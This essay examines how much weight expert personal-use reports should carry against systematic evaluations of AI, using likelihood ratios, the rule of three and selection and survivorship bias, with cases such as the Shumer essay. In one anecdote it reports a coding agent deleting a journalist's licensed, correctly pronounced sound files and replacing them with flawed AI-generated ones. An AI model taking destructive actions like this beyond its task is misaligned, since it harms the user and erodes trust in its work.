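# How much weight expert personal use should carry in judging AI capability

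## What does "I use it every day and it works" claim?

People judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is good enough for some job can draw on two kinds of evidence. A personal-use report is someone's account of how well the system worked when they used it, without a protocol fixed in advance. In a systematic evaluation, testers fix the tasks, conditions and scoring before they know the results, and then count all the results. Systematic evaluations include benchmarks, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of problems, and randomised controlled trials, which assign people or tasks by chance to conditions such as working with or without AI. The choice between these kinds of evidence existed before chatbots. Doctors have long had favourite treatments that seemed to work on their own patients, and owners of partly self-driving cars have opinions about how well the cars drive.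 How far to trust a personal-use report depends first on what the person is claiming, which is often less clear than it seems.

### One essay, four claims

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes AI autocomplete tools, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, put its readership at over 70 million and complained that its evidence was "almost entirely personal". In a shorter version published in Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) describes an ordinary Monday. He tells the AI in plain English what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. The system writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons and revises the design. When Shumer tries the app himself, "it's usually perfect".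 A couple of months earlier he was still steering the AI and making edits. Now, he writes, he is "no longer needed for the actual technical work" of his job, and he expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to go through the same thing within a few years.

That account contains four claims: the AI can build an app, it does so nearly every time, a person can leave it alone for four hours while it works, and Shumer gets more done with it than without it.

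The first is a claim about **capability**, which is what a system can do at least sometimes, under some conditions. A car has shown a capability if it has once crossed a city without its driver touching the controls. So has a chatbot that once named a rare disease the doctors had missed, or a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs by itself) that has built one working app. One genuine success is enough to establish the claim, which is probably why Shumer's critics hardly contest it. Chilson and Frazier (2026), two policy specialists who dislike the essay's gloom, begin their reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, by agreeing that AI completes long and complex tasks at record speed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, was much harsher, but he concedes in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that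 something has changed and that users can give the newest systems more latitude.

Marcus attacks the word "usually". **Reliability** is how often a system succeeds across the conditions in which people will use it. For the car, that means the share of all trips it completes safely, including those through snow and roadworks. For the chatbot, it means the share of correct answers across everyone who will consult it, including people who describe their symptoms vaguely. For the coding agent, it means the share of all the jobs users give it that end in working results. Shumer gives no count, so "usually" could mean six apps in ten or ninety-nine in a hundred. Marcus adds that the best-known measurement in the essay does not establish reliability either. It comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task (in human working time) an AI system can complete, and this estimate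 is based on a 50% success rate.

An agent's capability and reliability can differ widely. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Researchers call these quantities pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on two benchmarks, five times per task, and found that agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it consistently. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed but the overall reliability score improved only slightly. The benchmarks had only 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere.

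Even a user who gives a number may leave unclear what it counts. The journalist Kelsey Piper spent part of Christmas 2025 building a phonics game with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *I can't stop yelling at Claude Code*, published in The Argument, she writes that 99% of the time it "feels like magic". The agent also deleted a set of correctly pronounced English sounds, which she had obtained permission to use, and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong. Piper explains that she means 99% of the work completed, because the good steps went quickly and the repairs took ages. The percentage of her time that went well was therefore considerably lower, and neither percentage reflects how much harm losing a file does.

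**Readiness** is reliability high enough for a stated use at a stated level of human supervision. "It's ready" has no definite meaning unless both are specified. A lane-keeping system may be ready for a motorway with an attentive driver but far from ready to operate without one. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist to check doesn't need to be as reliable as software that sends patients home. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough when a person reviews an agent's output, but far too low when the agent acts alone.

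Shumer leaves the AI to build an app for four hours, but he has spent six years building an AI company and he tests the app when he returns. So his experience is evidence about unattended building followed by a skilled check, and weaker evidence about use by an accountant who could not spot a wrong figure in the output. Marcus quotes a programmer friend who shares much of Shumer's experience but warns that the closer these systems come to looking right, the more readily people trust them when they shouldn't. If so, good results may lead people to relax the supervision that made the system safe to use.

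Readers can also assume that the output was ready for production when the user never said so. On 3 January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, was widely quoted as saying that Claude Code had built in one hour what her team had spent the previous year building. Her post also said that the output was imperfect, but people repeated the part about a year's work in an hour. She narrowed the claim the next day. According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour* (2026), Google had built several versions over that year, she had prompted the agent with the ideas that survived, and the result was a "toy version", not production grade. She was still surprised by its quality.

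The last of Shumer's claims concerns **uplift**, which is the improvement in a person's speed, output or success caused by having AI help. Showing that the help caused the improvement requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. For example, we would need to know whether drivers with automatic braking crash less than they would without it, whether a doctor reaches more correct diagnoses with the chatbot than without it, and whether a programmer finishes sooner with the agent, counting the time spent checking its code. An unreliable tool can give uplift if its errors are easy to catch, and even a very capable one can give none if its errors take too much work to catch.

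*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the conflicting ways organisations use the term. The research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it to mean the help AI might give people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between one model version and the next. The sense used here is close to RAND's.

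A user who reports uplift has usually observed only how long the work takes with AI, not how long the same work would have taken without it. Chilson and Frazier describe a journalist, Georgia Fort, who saves ten hours of work by having ChatGPT format newsletters and edit videos. Fort can observe the hours she spends now, but she has to estimate the hours she would otherwise have spent, even if her estimate is sensible because she used to do the job by hand.

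### Who reports, and from where

Shumer writes as a founder and investor and says he tests every major release, so he is well placed to notice changes from one version to the next. But the apps he showcases are built from scratch, with no old code to break and no customer data to lose.

Executives tend to see a wide range of everyday uses but little of how the models work. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had used ChatGPT daily for three years when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Smith (2025), in *‘I’m not going back’*, reports that Benioff switched after two hours with the new model, praising its reasoning, speed, images and video. His three years of use gave him a solid basis for judging ChatGPT, but two hours with Gemini 3, though long enough to notice that it was faster, gave him little chance to see its rarer mistakes. Among professionals, Shumer's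 essay describes the managing partner of a large law firm, who uses AI for hours every day and likens it to a team of associates. Few people are better able to judge a legal draft, but he is anonymous and readers have only Shumer's account of his verdict.

Engineers can inspect how the product is built. Dogan's advice to doubters, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), was to try a coding agent in a field where they are already expert and "can be the judge of the artifacts". This is good advice for judging quality, because someone who has built the same system before will see weaknesses that an executive clicking through the screens will miss. Some engineers also describe what they did, which is harder to exaggerate than an opinion. In *November Inflection* (2026), on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, a programmer with almost four decades of experience recounts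 writing a final line of code by hand in late 2025 and shipping plenty of AI-written code since.

Commentators who try every model can compare many of them. Willison asks each new one to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, which is a silly task but the same one for every model. He openly presents his broader judgments as impressions. In January 2026 he wrote that it "genuinely feels to me" as if the models of the previous November had crossed an invisible line in coding.

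Sceptics look for failures, so they find kinds that contented users never trigger. Marcus tried Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and reported in Fortune (2025) that it had invented a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, and could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. These are personal-use reports of the same form as Shumer's. An invented earthquake, like a finished app, proves that a system sometimes produces such a result, but not how often. Both kinds of report also go out of date. Shumer tells readers who were disappointed by ChatGPT in 2023 that their experience no longer counts, and he is right, but by the same reasoning his own experience one Monday in February 2026 is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

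### Why people rely on use anyway

One reason is timing. The models that impressed Shumer most came out on 5 February 2026, only days before he posted, and he acknowledged in the longer original, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), that METR had not yet measured them. For those few days, use was nearly all the evidence available, apart from whatever the developers had published. That week was not unusual. In his May 2026 talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison recalled that the title of best model had changed hands five times between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around November 2025, "depending mostly on vibes". A careful six-month trial will often describe a product that its maker has already replaced.

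Distrust of benchmark scores is the other big reason. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described his own "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks", which he attributed to how models are now trained. A benchmark needs answers that a computer can check, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on problems of that kind. A team can therefore build practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark without copying its questions. The score then rises faster than the general ability it is supposed to measure.

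*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own prompts and judge the answers by their own criteria. This is the nearest research term to a personal-use report. Of 51 volunteers, 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common complaint was that benchmarks miss how well a model fits a person's workflow and style. The volunteers came from sites such as X and Reddit and nearly all used AI daily, so the figure applies to enthusiasts, not the public.

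The same researchers then ran an experiment suggesting that a benchmark ranking and a user's contrary impression could both be accurate, each for its own tasks and criteria. They rewrote standard coding problems to suit different kinds of user and had language models judge the answers from that user's point of view. For a beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the original wording and 77% on the personalised wording. Rewrites that were not personalised left the result almost unchanged, at 6%. The evidence is limited because the tasks were short and the judges were models.

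People also believe what they have seen. The writer Danilo Campos, quoted in Willison (2023), warned critics that calling AI useless destroys their credibility with everyone whose own experience shows otherwise. Those users have a stronger case than the critics about what AI can do.

### Evidential weight

The likelihood ratio makes it possible to say how much a report should move a reader. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

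likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(report, if the claim is false)

The reader's odds on the claim after seeing the report are the odds they gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. From here on, the "evidential weight" of a report means how far its likelihood ratio for a stated claim is from 1, in either direction.

Suppose a daily user writes that a coding agent "works". To use invented numbers, perhaps 50 in 100 such users would write this if the agent can build a working app, and perhaps 2 in 100 would write it through error or exaggeration if it can't. The statement is 25 times as likely if the agent has the capability, so a reader who started at even odds should now be about 96% sure that it does. Suppose the reader accepts this and then asks whether the agent is ready to run unattended on a company's live database. If it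 is ready, 60 in 100 users might write that it works. If it isn't, 40 in 100 might still write it, because an agent can do well on small projects and still damage a live database. The ratio is now only 1.5, which raises even odds to 60%.

The same calculation applies to reports of failure. If 1 in 100 users of a ready agent would report deleted files, against 10 in 100 users of an unready one, then one such report from a randomly chosen user has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. It lowers the probability that the agent is ready from 50% to about 9%, a much bigger shift than the happy user's report produced. But it is almost no evidence against the claim that the agent can build an app. Piper lost her sound files and still ended up with a working game.

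## What can one person's use prove?

A single user, even an excitable one, can prove that an AI has a capability with one genuine success that other people can check, no matter how many other users have failed. A failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing, because the user may have worded the request badly or picked the wrong settings, and another try might have worked.

The usual statement of this asymmetry comes from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who spent much of mid-2020 getting GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, to produce poems and parodies. That July he tweeted a reminder to other users, which a commenter quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020): "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate an answer. GPT-3 assigned a probability to every possible next piece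 of text and drew one at random, so the same request could produce a good answer on one attempt and nonsense on the next. The remark resembles the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's older maxim that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

In his essay on GPT-3, Gwern collects failures that turned out to be the tester's fault. OpenAI's own researchers got below-chance scores from GPT-3 on a standard test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With a better prompt (the text a user gives the model), it scored over 70%. Its arithmetic was also much better when people wrote the numbers with commas. Gwern compares this to giving a child an IQ test, where nobody gets a top score by accident but a bored or frightened child can easily get a low one.

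### Successes that other people can check

The success has to be real, though, and users can be fooled in several ways. A model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is only four times as likely from a model that always answers the question correctly as from one that picks at random. Users can also mistake memorization for skill. When Gwern asked GPT-3 for new versions of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it always reproduced chunks of the original, and a user who didn't know the poem might have been very impressed.

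A published example may also be the best of many. Gwern read 50 to 100 poems from the older GPT-2 for each one worth keeping, but only three to five from GPT-3. Each poem he kept shows that the model could produce it. To judge the model's typical poem, a reader also needs to know how many were read for each one kept, and most people who post an AI's poem don't say.

A computer science result from November 2026 avoids these problems about as well as anything can. Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called the minimum spanning tree. If the possible links form a ring, the company should leave out the most expensive one, and finding it among m links takes m − 1 comparisons. Theorists wanted a method for any network that makes no random choices and whose running time also grows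 only in proportion to the number of links. The best known method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows almost imperceptibly as the network gets larger. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls closing this gap "a huge open problem for decades". His wife Dana had spent roughly two years on it.

On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song solved the open problem named in the title of their paper, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

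Readers can accept that the method works without sharing their opinion of Astra, because the argument is public and even someone who dislikes AI can check it line by line. Other researchers have also used it. Before the month was out, Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, had adapted part of the method to show that 5.824 comparisons per link are always enough, where the previous explicit figure was 944. Sometimes readers don't need to trust human checkers either. OpenAI's models helped with some of the proofs in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a neighbouring problem. It comes with files for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically.

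Readers do have to trust Khanna and his colleagues' account of how they divided the work with the AI. Checking the theorem can't confirm that the ideas came from Astra, because the theorem would be just as true if the three of them had thought of it themselves. Researchers seldom give away credit for a famous result, which makes their account easier to believe. But one theorem, however hard, doesn't show how many other open problems Astra would fail on.

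### What a failure leaves open

Sceptics' anecdotes need the same treatment. In 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. They screened the questions on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game whose makers had retrained the model to tell exciting stories. According to Gwern, when Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them and failed the rest, so the game accounted for half of the original failures.

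Settings can mislead in the same way. A comment in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* gives the example of setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. The model then produces its most likely continuation every time. If that continuation is wrong, a critic can repeat the question a hundred times and get the same wrong answer. These failures look like solid proof that the model can't do the task, even when it would nearly always answer correctly at other settings.

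A model can score badly on a benchmark because its answers were marked wrongly. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) examines why the best models had low scores on advanced physics when physicists who used them at work often had a better impression. Faculty and graduate researchers reviewed the problems, the official solutions and the models' answers. They found that most of the supposed errors they audited came from the grader, the official solution or an ambiguous question. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on one set of physics problems rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The corrected figure covers only the questions that the experts kept, so part of the rise may come from dropping the others. Still, the physicists' personal experience had been a better guide than the original scores. A sceptic who posts a model's "wrong" answer could also be mistaken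 about the right one, and usually nobody checks.

An expert can sometimes turn a model's failure into a success by correcting it. In a September 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson described getting a wrong answer from GPT-5 on a problem in quantum complexity theory. He told the model how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds of this it gave him something better. This shows what GPT-5 could do with an expert correcting it, which is a weaker ability than solving the problem alone. Aaronson added that "right now" AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper, at least not a correct and good one. He was right to limit the claim to that time, since the spanning-tree ideas came fourteen months later.

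But "you prompted it wrong" can't be an excuse forever. Supporters of GPT-3 had suggested a prompt that told it to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense questions instead of answering them seriously. Davis tried a version of this prompt, added three examples to help the model, and published every question he ran with it, not just the worst results. GPT-3 now sometimes answered "Yo be real" to sensible questions, and "I don't know" to many quite easy ones. A prompt that fixes one failure may cause another, and a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which prompt to use.

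Repeated failures are also increasingly strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, though they never prove it. Suppose a model with the capability would show it in 30% of competent attempts. The chance that it would fail ten times in a row is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A reader who began at even odds should now put the chance that the model has the capability at roughly 3%. This works only if the attempts differ, so ten repeats of one prompt at temperature zero count as a single attempt.

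A tester can get better evidence by looking at more than the answers. Gwern gave GPT-3 examples of parity problems, which ask whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and inspected the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. They stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. This is far stronger evidence that GPT-3 lacked the ability than a wrong answer would be, because a model that had begun to learn the rule should have given the right answer at least a slightly higher probability.

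A failed prompt may still be good evidence about reliability, since most users will write ordinary prompts and keep the default settings. An enthusiast who responds with a cleverer prompt that works has shown that the model can do the task, but perhaps also that it doesn't do it reliably for ordinary users.

### Ten thousand clean miles

People often argue that a self-driving car or an AI agent is ready because someone has used it for, say, a year without a serious problem. We can calculate how strongly that record supports the claim.

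Suppose a supervised self-driving car has the same small probability p of a serious failure in every mile, and that one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of a mile without a serious failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n such miles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want to find the largest p for which that chance is still at least one in twenty.

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the **rule of three**: if n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The approximation is good once n passes about 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

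After 10,000 clean miles the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about one serious failure per 3,300 miles. If the car failed more often than that, fewer than one driver in twenty would get through 10,000 miles without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, since 3/n is a ceiling and not an estimate. But a driver with nothing except the clean run to go on can't confidently rule out a serious failure every 4,000 miles, and that would be a terrible car. Bringing the ceiling down to one per million miles takes three million clean miles, or 300 years at 10,000 miles a year. (RAND used arithmetic of this kind in a well-known estimate of how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety.)

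Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule to 1975 in the medical literature and describes it as a regulatory requirement. For any report of zero events, another guide for medical researchers, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

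The n in the rule should include only the cases where the user would have noticed a failure. This is easy to forget with AI. A driver can hardly miss a crash, but a manager who relies on an agent's summaries of contracts, and never opens the contracts, may have had several serious failures in a year he thinks had none.

### How far belief should move

The rule of three ignores what the reader thought beforehand and what the alternatives are. To bring those in, suppose that "ready" means one serious failure per million miles and "not ready" means one per 50,000, and that the reader is sure the car is one or the other. Then:

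P(10,000 clean miles, if ready) = (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

P(10,000 clean miles, if not ready) = (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2. A reader who gave the car a 20% chance of being ready had odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by the ratio raises them to 0.30, a probability of about 23%.

A clean year of attentive driving is very little evidence that the car is ready, even if the driver is expert, honest and observant. Out of 100 people driving the car that isn't ready, 82 would have had the same clean year and could truthfully have written the same review.

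The table shows how other results would change the same reader's view. It uses the same two failure rates throughout and treats every mile as independent.

| What drivers observe | Likelihood ratio for "ready" | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles, no serious failure | 1.2 | 23% |
| 10,000 miles, one serious failure | 0.06 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 miles, no serious failure | 6.7 | 63% |
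| 1 million miles, three serious failures | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 million miles, seven serious failures | 0.14 | 3.4% |

Here too a failure is stronger evidence than a clean run, since one serious failure in 10,000 miles is about 16 times as likely in the car that isn't ready. But this assumes the reader picked the driver in advance. Suppose 1,000 people each drive 10,000 miles in a car that is ready. Together they should have about ten serious failures, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. If readers hear about any failure that occurs, they will almost certainly hear of one whether or not the car is ready, so hearing of one has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. People also choose which experiences to post, which is a further problem. A critic who wants to use the failure as evidence has to say how many miles of driving it came from.

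Pooling drivers' records solves much of this. A hundred drivers who each cover 10,000 miles cover a million miles together, and the record no longer has to be spotless. Three serious failures in that distance would be overwhelming evidence that the car is ready in the sense defined here, since the other car would have had about 20. Each driver alone would provide almost no evidence, and at least 97 of them would have seen no serious failures. Their clean years become valuable when someone counts all of them, together with the failures.

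One person's use is also much stronger evidence when failures are common. Suppose a coding agent counts as "ready" if it fails on 1 task in 100 and "not ready" if it fails on 1 in 5. A programmer gives it 30 typical tasks, checks the results properly, and finds all 30 correct. The probability of that is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, if the agent is ready, and 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is roughly 600, so someone who had put the chance that the agent is ready at 20% should now put it above 99%. A careful user can therefore find out within a week or two whether an agent fails one job in five, but would learn almost nothing in that time about whether it wipes a database once in 50,000 jobs.

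The arithmetic so far assumes that trials are independent, but one person's trials usually aren't. Ten thousand miles might be 500 trips along the same 20-mile commute. Suppose the car fails at junctions with worn road markings. The commute either has such a junction or doesn't, so the driver learns little after the first few trips.

Adding users helps only to the extent that their use differs. Suppose 100 programmers at 100 companies each give an agent 30 tasks, and it completes them all. If all 3,000 tasks are independent, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1%. But if the agent succeeds or fails on all 30 tasks together, depending on whether it can handle that company's code, there have been only 100 independent trials, and the agent might still be useless at up to 3% of companies.

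People who use the same model also share its faults. A bad update reaches all of them at once, and no amount of trouble-free use the week before can predict it. Critics can also miscount, because fifty complaints the morning after a bad update are closer to evidence of one failure than of fifty.

### Failures that the user prevented

A careful supervisor also removes some of the evidence. If a self-driving car drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes the wheel, she will never know whether it would have corrected itself. She shouldn't wait to find out, but if she later reports a year without a crash, that record reflects her interventions as well as the car's ability.

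Suppose the driver in the earlier example catches 19 out of 20 serious failures before they cause a crash. She then crashes once per million miles, instead of once per 50,000, if the car isn't ready, and once per 20 million if it is. The more failures she catches, the less her crash-free record shows about the car. Here, the likelihood ratio of 10,000 miles without a crash falls from 1.2 to 1.01, which moves a 20% belief that the car is ready to only 20.2%.

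She could instead count the times she took over, but that can overstate the car's failures, because a nervous driver often grabs the wheel when nothing would have happened. Two honest owners can therefore disagree about the same car, with a relaxed one who counts crashes rating it highly and an anxious one who counts takeovers rating it poorly.

Programmers have the same difficulty when they approve each command before an agent runs it. A programmer who stops the agent from deleting a folder may not know whether this prevented a disaster or whether the agent was about to make a backup. The programmer can find out by letting the agent continue in a disposable copy of the project, much as engineers can replay a takeover in a simulator with the human's action removed, but few ordinary users do this.

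None of this matters much to a driver who only wants to know whether to keep using the car as attentively as before, because her record comes from exactly that kind of use.

### How people judge risks they have rarely met

Hardly anyone does this arithmetic before forming an opinion. Psychologists have studied what people do instead, and the standard experiment is in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004). The paper opens with parents and doctors who disagree about a vaccine. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Doctors know the same figure, but few have seen a case, since even a doctor who had vaccinated 1,000 children would have only about a 7% chance of having seen one. The researchers suspected that this experience leads doctors to give the risk less weight than parents do.

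To test this, they gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small sums of real money. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and had to learn by pressing them. Each press drew a random outcome at no cost, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

In the problem most like a risky AI system, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. When the choice was between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3, 64% of the readers chose the larger, rarer prize, but only 12% of the button-pressers did. Across the six problems,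 the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction the researchers would expect if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

This is largely because the students stopped early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times each, before feeling confident enough to choose. With so few draws, most people see a rare event less often than its probability suggests, if at all. In one problem, 18 of 25 students never saw a prize that came up 10% of the time. Owners of the car that isn't ready are even more likely to miss a problem, since 82% of them see nothing wrong in 10,000 miles.

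The students also gave more weight to what they had seen last. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the latest few draws, so this also tends to make people underweight it. The effect reverses for anyone who has just seen one. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. A user whose agent deleted his files yesterday is probably no better at judging how often that happens than one whose agent has worked without incident for a month.

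Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the experiment might show nothing unusual about the mind. People who never see the rare event may be weighing what they saw sensibly, in which case the error lies in the sample rather than their judgment. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. The dispute matters less to someone reading a review of an AI system than to psychologists, because a user who has met no failures and reasons perfectly from that sample will still be too confident if the sample was too small.

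If small samples were the whole problem, telling users the true failure rate should fix it. Later experiments suggest that this fix doesn't last. People who knew the odds chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to accept the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing how their choices turned out, they tended to prefer the gamble.

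These results come from laboratory experiments with trivial stakes. Hertwig and colleagues also counted anything with a probability of up to 20% as rare, and serious crashes are far less common than that. People may take more care when a mistake could lose their company's data, but they also have many more uneventful days in which to stop worrying about it.

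## How do familiar conditions and survivorship distort reports?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the reader picked the user in advance and that the user's tasks were typical, but neither is usually true of a social media post. A **selection effect** is a distortion caused by systematic differences between the cases observed and the cases that matter. Users try an AI system on tasks they know, learn to avoid what fails, and give up if it disappoints them. Readers then hear mostly about the striking results, so the reports can mislead even if nobody lies or exaggerates.

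### Familiar tasks

Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 95% of routine jobs and 50% of unusual ones, and a company's work is half of each. The agent would succeed on 72.5% of the company's jobs. But a programmer trying it out will probably start with jobs she knows well, because she can describe them clearly and check the results. If four in five of her jobs are routine, she sees a success rate of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%.

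An expert who uses an agent for a few weeks learns which jobs it gets wrong and does those herself. Its success rate on the jobs she still gives it might then rise to 95%. She may well tell her colleagues that the agent has got much better, although it hasn't changed. The figure is right for the way she works, since knowing what to delegate is a real skill, but it would mislead a manager who wants to give the agent her whole job.

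Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can observe these choices on a large scale. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compared how often Claude succeeded with how long each task would have taken a person. Among customers who send Claude requests through their own software, the success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours. On the chat website it fell more slowly, and extrapolation suggests it would reach 50% at about 19 hours. METR's estimate for Sonnet 4.5, a Claude model of that period, was two hours.

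METR assigns every model the same software tasks, whereas Claude's users choose their own. Appel and colleagues point out that Claude's success rates therefore partly reflect users' judgment about what will work, and overstate its ability if people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail. The comparison can't show how large this effect is. People on the chat website also correct Claude as they go, which probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results. In addition, Claude estimated both the task lengths and its own success rates.

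### Users who stop

**Survivorship bias** is the selection effect that arises when we hear only from those who continued or succeeded. The usual example is the bombers that statistician Abraham Wald studied in the Second World War. The planes that came back had few holes in their engines, because planes hit there tended not to come back.

Suppose 1,000 people try the coding agent from the earlier example. Half do only routine work, and the agent succeeds 95% of the time for them. The other half do only unusual work, and it succeeds 50% of the time. Three months later, 90% of the first group still use the agent, but only 20% of the second do. That leaves 450 users from the first group and 100 from the second, whose average success rate is (450 × 95% + 100 × 50%) ÷ 550, or about 87%. The average among everyone who tried it was 72.5%. A survey of current users would miss the 450 people who left,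 400 of whom had seen the agent fail half the time.

Real usage data can also miss people who quit. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. Comparing people who brought the same narrow kind of task reduced the difference to about 3 points, and adding controls for factors such as country and model raised it to 4. Practice may explain the difference, but Anthropic acknowledges an "inherent survivorship bias", since it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left. Controlling for task or country can't correct for that. Researchers would need to follow everyone who signed up in a given week, including those who quit, and see whether the same people improved.

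The same data is some evidence that experienced users don't retreat to easy work. For each extra year since signing up, users' prompts required almost one more year of schooling to understand. They may still be avoiding tasks the AI fails at.

The worst experiences may never be reported. A driver who dies in a crash posts no review, and a company that closes after an agent wipes its data drops off the list of customers to survey. Other victims don't know that AI harmed them. For example, a patient might follow a chatbot's bad advice and blame the illness for the result. Crash records, insurance claims and court cases are likely to reveal more about these outcomes than reviews do.

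### One clean record among a thousand drivers

Even if every user were typical and nobody left, readers would still have to consider how a report reached them. The self-driving car from the previous section has one serious failure per million miles if it is ready and one per 50,000 if it isn't. If a thousand people each drive it for 10,000 miles, about 990 of them should have clean records if the car is ready, and about 819 if it isn't.

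Suppose each driver with a clean record has a 2% chance of posting about it. The chance that at least one of them posts is 1 − 0.98⁹⁹⁰ for the ready car and 1 − 0.98⁸¹⁹ for the other, both above 99.9999%. A reader who comes across a happy owner's post learns almost nothing about whether the car is ready, because such a post would almost certainly exist for either car.

The table shows that much depends on how the reader heard of a record. It assumes that people can find out about every serious failure among the 1,000 drivers.

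| What the reader learns | Probability if ready | Probability if not ready | Likelihood ratio for "ready" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 1,000 posts a clean record | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 |
| One driver, picked at random, has a clean record | 99% | 82% | 1.2 |
| Fifty drivers, picked at random, all have clean records | 61% | 0.005% | about 13,000 |
| One driver, picked at random, has had a serious failure | 1% | 18% | 0.05 |
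| A critic finds five serious failures among the 1,000 drivers | 97% | almost 100% | 0.97 |

Fifty clean records can be very strong evidence that a car is ready or almost no evidence, depending on how they were chosen. If a researcher picks 50 drivers before looking at their records, and all 50 are clean, the car is almost certainly ready. An owners' club could instead ask its members for clean records and publish the first 50 it received. But it could do that with either car, since each would have more than 800 to choose from, and the two sets of testimonials might look identical.

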